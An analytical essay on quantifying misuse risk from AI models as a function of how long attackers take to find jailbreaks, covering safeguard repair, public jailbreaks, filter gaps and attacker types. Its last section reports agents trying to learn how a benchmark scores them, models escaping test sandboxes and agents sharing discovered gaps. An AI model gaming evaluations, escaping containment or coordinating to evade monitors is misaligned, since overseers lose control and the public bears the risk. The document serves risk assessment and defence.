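Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the harm from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after t hours of work, and f(t) is the distribution of hours that attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The risk that the model adds is R with the model minus R without it.

In this calculation, safeguards reduce risk by making each attempt take longer. If an attacker needs r answers to reach a certain point and gets Q answers an hour from an unguarded model, reaching that point takes r/Q hours. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) hours, where E(r) is the total time spent getting past them. Safeguards don't change the attacker's chance of success at that point, but some attackers will give up before they reach it.

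Suppose that 20 people a year attempt something that would do $50 million of harm, and that anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. If they all finished, the expected harm would be $100 million a year. The work takes 400 hours without AI, or 100 hours with an unguarded model that answers 50 questions. Attackers will spend 100 hours on average, again with an exponential distribution. Finding a jailbreak takes seven hours.

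| Situation | Hours needed | Share who finish | Annual risk | Risk added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 400 | 1.8% | $1.8 million | – |
| Model without safeguards | 100 | 37% | $37 million | $35 million |
| Safeguards, but one jailbreak works throughout | 107 | 34% | $34 million | $32 million |
| Safeguards, and each jailbreak stops working after three answers | 219 | 11% | $11 million | $9 million |

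A seven-hour search deters 97% of people whose patience averages two hours, but only 7% of these attackers, who are prepared to spend weeks. Most of the protection in the last row comes from repair, which forces the attacker to find 17 jailbreaks instead of one. An assessor therefore needs to know the total search time for the whole project, not just the time to the first jailbreak. Even the last row may understate the risk. If each new jailbreak is a variant of the previous one and takes only an hour to find, the total falls to 123 hours and the annual risk rises to $29 million.

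The inputs are also uncertain. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model and rely on expert judgement for the number of attempts, the harm each would cause and attackers' patience. Records of real misuse help only a little because they can't show how many people went unnoticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for example, covers operations the company disrupted over eight months in seven areas, including biological misuse.

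Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simpler method. They also multiply attempts, the probability of success and harm, but adjust the result by a single factor for how people access the AI model. The factor is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights, since anyone can remove the safeguards. They chose these values for illustration and say that this part of their method has the weakest evidence.

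The factor for open weights should depend on how good the public service's safeguards are. In the two-hour example, releasing the weights would raise the 10-minute model's risk by only about 9%, because its safeguards stopped few people, but would multiply the seven-hour model's risk by about 33.

### When a jailbreak becomes public

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to everyone. The program gives each attempt a random starting date. Until the jailbreak appears, an attacker's chance of success rises slowly, as it would with working safeguards. After that, the attacker keeps the progress already made and advances as fast as someone using an unguarded model. The program adds up the expected harm from attempts that succeed each day, converts it to an annual rate and averages many runs.

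The risk rises gradually because attackers still have weeks of work to do. In the published example, it takes three months to pass the developer's limit. The developer has promised to act within one month of a forecast that the risk will exceed the limit, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The developer therefore keeps testing after release and updates the forecast with each new result. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as a "continuous signal of risk".

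The three-month figure comes from example settings, not measurements. The method also suits only slow threats, because a developer that takes a month to respond will be too late if an attacker needs the model for just two days. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work. They also assume that publication doesn't lead more people to try. That seems optimistic, and doubling the number of attempts would double the risk.

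Another assumption is that a jailbroken model is as capable as an unguarded one. This used to look cautious. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that most jailbreaks it had seen appeared to make the model less capable, and counted this as a further reduction in risk, though it had done only limited testing. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding in its title, and a jailbreak barely reduced GPT-5.6's score in OpenAI's own test. Assessors should now test the particular jailbreak before lowering an estimate on the grounds that it weakens the model.

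### Adding a date and a set of tools

Anthropic's February report comes close to applying the dated rule in estimating the risk that its models help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10–20% of days, and knew of none in the previous six months or more. It thought an attacker was less likely to find one privately or buy one. Its evidence included a bounty of up to $45,000, which had attracted more than 100 active searchers a month.

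The report also lists developments that would undermine the estimate. One is evidence that jailbreaks are worth more than the bounty, since finders might then sell them instead of reporting them. Another is a change in how long an attacker needs access to the model.

The risk depends heavily on how long an attacker needs access. If jailbreaks are available on one day in ten, at random, an attacker who needs help on 40 separate days would need about 400 days, while one who needs a single session is almost certain to get it within three months. Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but says it can't be confident of this. It also acknowledges that fixing privately reported jailbreaks took longer than it had hoped.

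An estimate should also state its date and the tools it assumes, because without them it would sound like a general promise. Timm and colleagues explain that their dollar figures apply to an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit, and for other attackers they offer only a relative comparison between models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate would be that finding a universal jailbreak at random with that toolkit, in the week of 13 July 2026, would cost at least about $14,000 on average.

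A fixed toolkit lets assessors compare models, but it gradually stops resembling what attackers use. Assessors can therefore run the old toolkit to measure progress and a current one to estimate risk. The choice of toolkit also needs outside scrutiny, because a developer could make its safeguards look strong by testing them with weak tools.

The expiry date depends on how quickly tools change and how much harm an outdated estimate could leave out. Suppose the five-minute tool from the first example appears at a random time during the year, and the developer needs a month to make the search take seven hours again. If nobody tests again that year, the expected harm is about $5 million. Testing every three months lowers it to about $2.2 million, and noticing the tool as soon as it appears lowers it to about $1.1 million. An estimate should therefore expire early if certain events occur, such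 as the publication of a jailbreak.

A new test can also show that the search has become harder, as AISI's timings of two systems did. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. But one of its examples is tampering with a model's training data, which is weak evidence about the time needed to find a jailbreak.

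### Accidental failures

An assessor should estimate the risk of an accidental failure from its frequency in ordinary use. Nobody has to search for such a failure, so attackers' patience doesn't matter. The worst-case rule would greatly overstate the risk, because it treats a failure that happens once in ten million queries as if it happened every time. A service that handles ten million queries a day would have one such failure a day on average. If each failure costs $1,000, the expected loss is $365,000 a year.

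This estimate also needs a date, but changes in how people use the model matter more than changes in attackers' tools. A failure that is rare in short conversations may be common when the model works alone for hours.

In a draft on AI security policy, Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) points out that models can do serious damage without an attacker, and that an attacker who can give a model input can also trigger misbehaviour deliberately. The same flaw may therefore need two estimates, one for accidents and one for attacks, which the assessor adds together. In the example above, an attacker who learned to trigger the failure and did so 10,000 times would cause $10 million of damage, far more than a year of accidents.

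### Unskilled misuse

The effort of finding a flaw lowers risk most when attackers have little skill, time or money. The worst-case rule overstates the danger from these attackers, and the cost rule is reasonable if they have to search for flaws themselves. Tests should also resemble what they would do. An experiment described by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, imitated a lone individual who used only conversation and persuasion, not technical jailbreaks. An estimate based only on experts' technical attacks could miss an easier method.

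Publication can remove this protection quickly. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The dated rule would have given V4-Pro almost no credit for search effort, starting on the day of its release.

A gap in the safeguards can also make searching unnecessary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, vetted by outside vendors whose screening was often weak. The gap was open when Anthropic made its February estimate, and these people did not have to spend any time jailbreaking the filtered service. An assessor therefore has to check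 every route to a model before using the search time for the best-defended route.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that attackers can also switch to another developer's model. If the 10-minute and seven-hour models can give the same help, an attacker who starts with the 10-minute model has a 92% chance of getting it. The seven-hour model's safeguards lower the risk from that model, but they hardly change the total risk until the 10-minute model's safeguards improve.

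### Well-funded attackers

A criminal group or government can spend $14,000 or hire several experts without much difficulty. If its patience averages 1,000 hours, a seven-hour search deters it less than 1% of the time. The worst-case rule is then nearly exact, and it is much simpler than estimating a discount close to zero.

Anthropic's February report reflects this difference. For novices making known weapons, it relied heavily on Anthropic's filters being hard to get past. For better-resourced groups developing new weapons, it relied on the models' limited abilities and said that Anthropic had not yet extended its strongest safeguards to that threat. It recommended that developers show that even a well-staffed attacker is unlikely to jailbreak their models reliably, once those models can give such groups significant help.

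Search effort can still matter against these attackers if it is enormous, like the effort of guessing a cryptographic key, or if it delays them long enough for a repair. The race formula can represent that delay better than a patience curve. The assessor should use the search speed of a large team with good tools, though. A jailbreak that takes one expert seven hours to find will seldom delay such a team for long.

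### A model acting against its developer

Clymer and colleagues set this case aside. Their argument depends on the model behaving in tests as it will in use, and they consider it unlikely that a model would pretend to be safe in order to help novices cause harm. That assumption is reasonable for misuse, but it leaves open how to count search effort when the model itself is looking for a way around its restrictions.

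The cost rule fits poorly because an agent doesn't have to pay for its time. In the July 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's agents spent days on the company's own computers trying to learn how the benchmark would score them. Measured jailbreak times don't help either, because they describe how long people take to get past a model's safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, models' recent escapes from isolated test environments happened during tests of their hacking ability, with those safeguards switched off.

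Limiting each agent's running time gives little protection when many agents run at once, because the first to find a gap can tell the others. A developer should therefore follow the worst-case rule when designing the barriers.

Search effort can still lower the risk if the developer monitors the search, but an alarm has to stop every agent at once. If it stops only the agent that set it off, the others keep searching, and if nobody responds to it for several days, it gives no protection.
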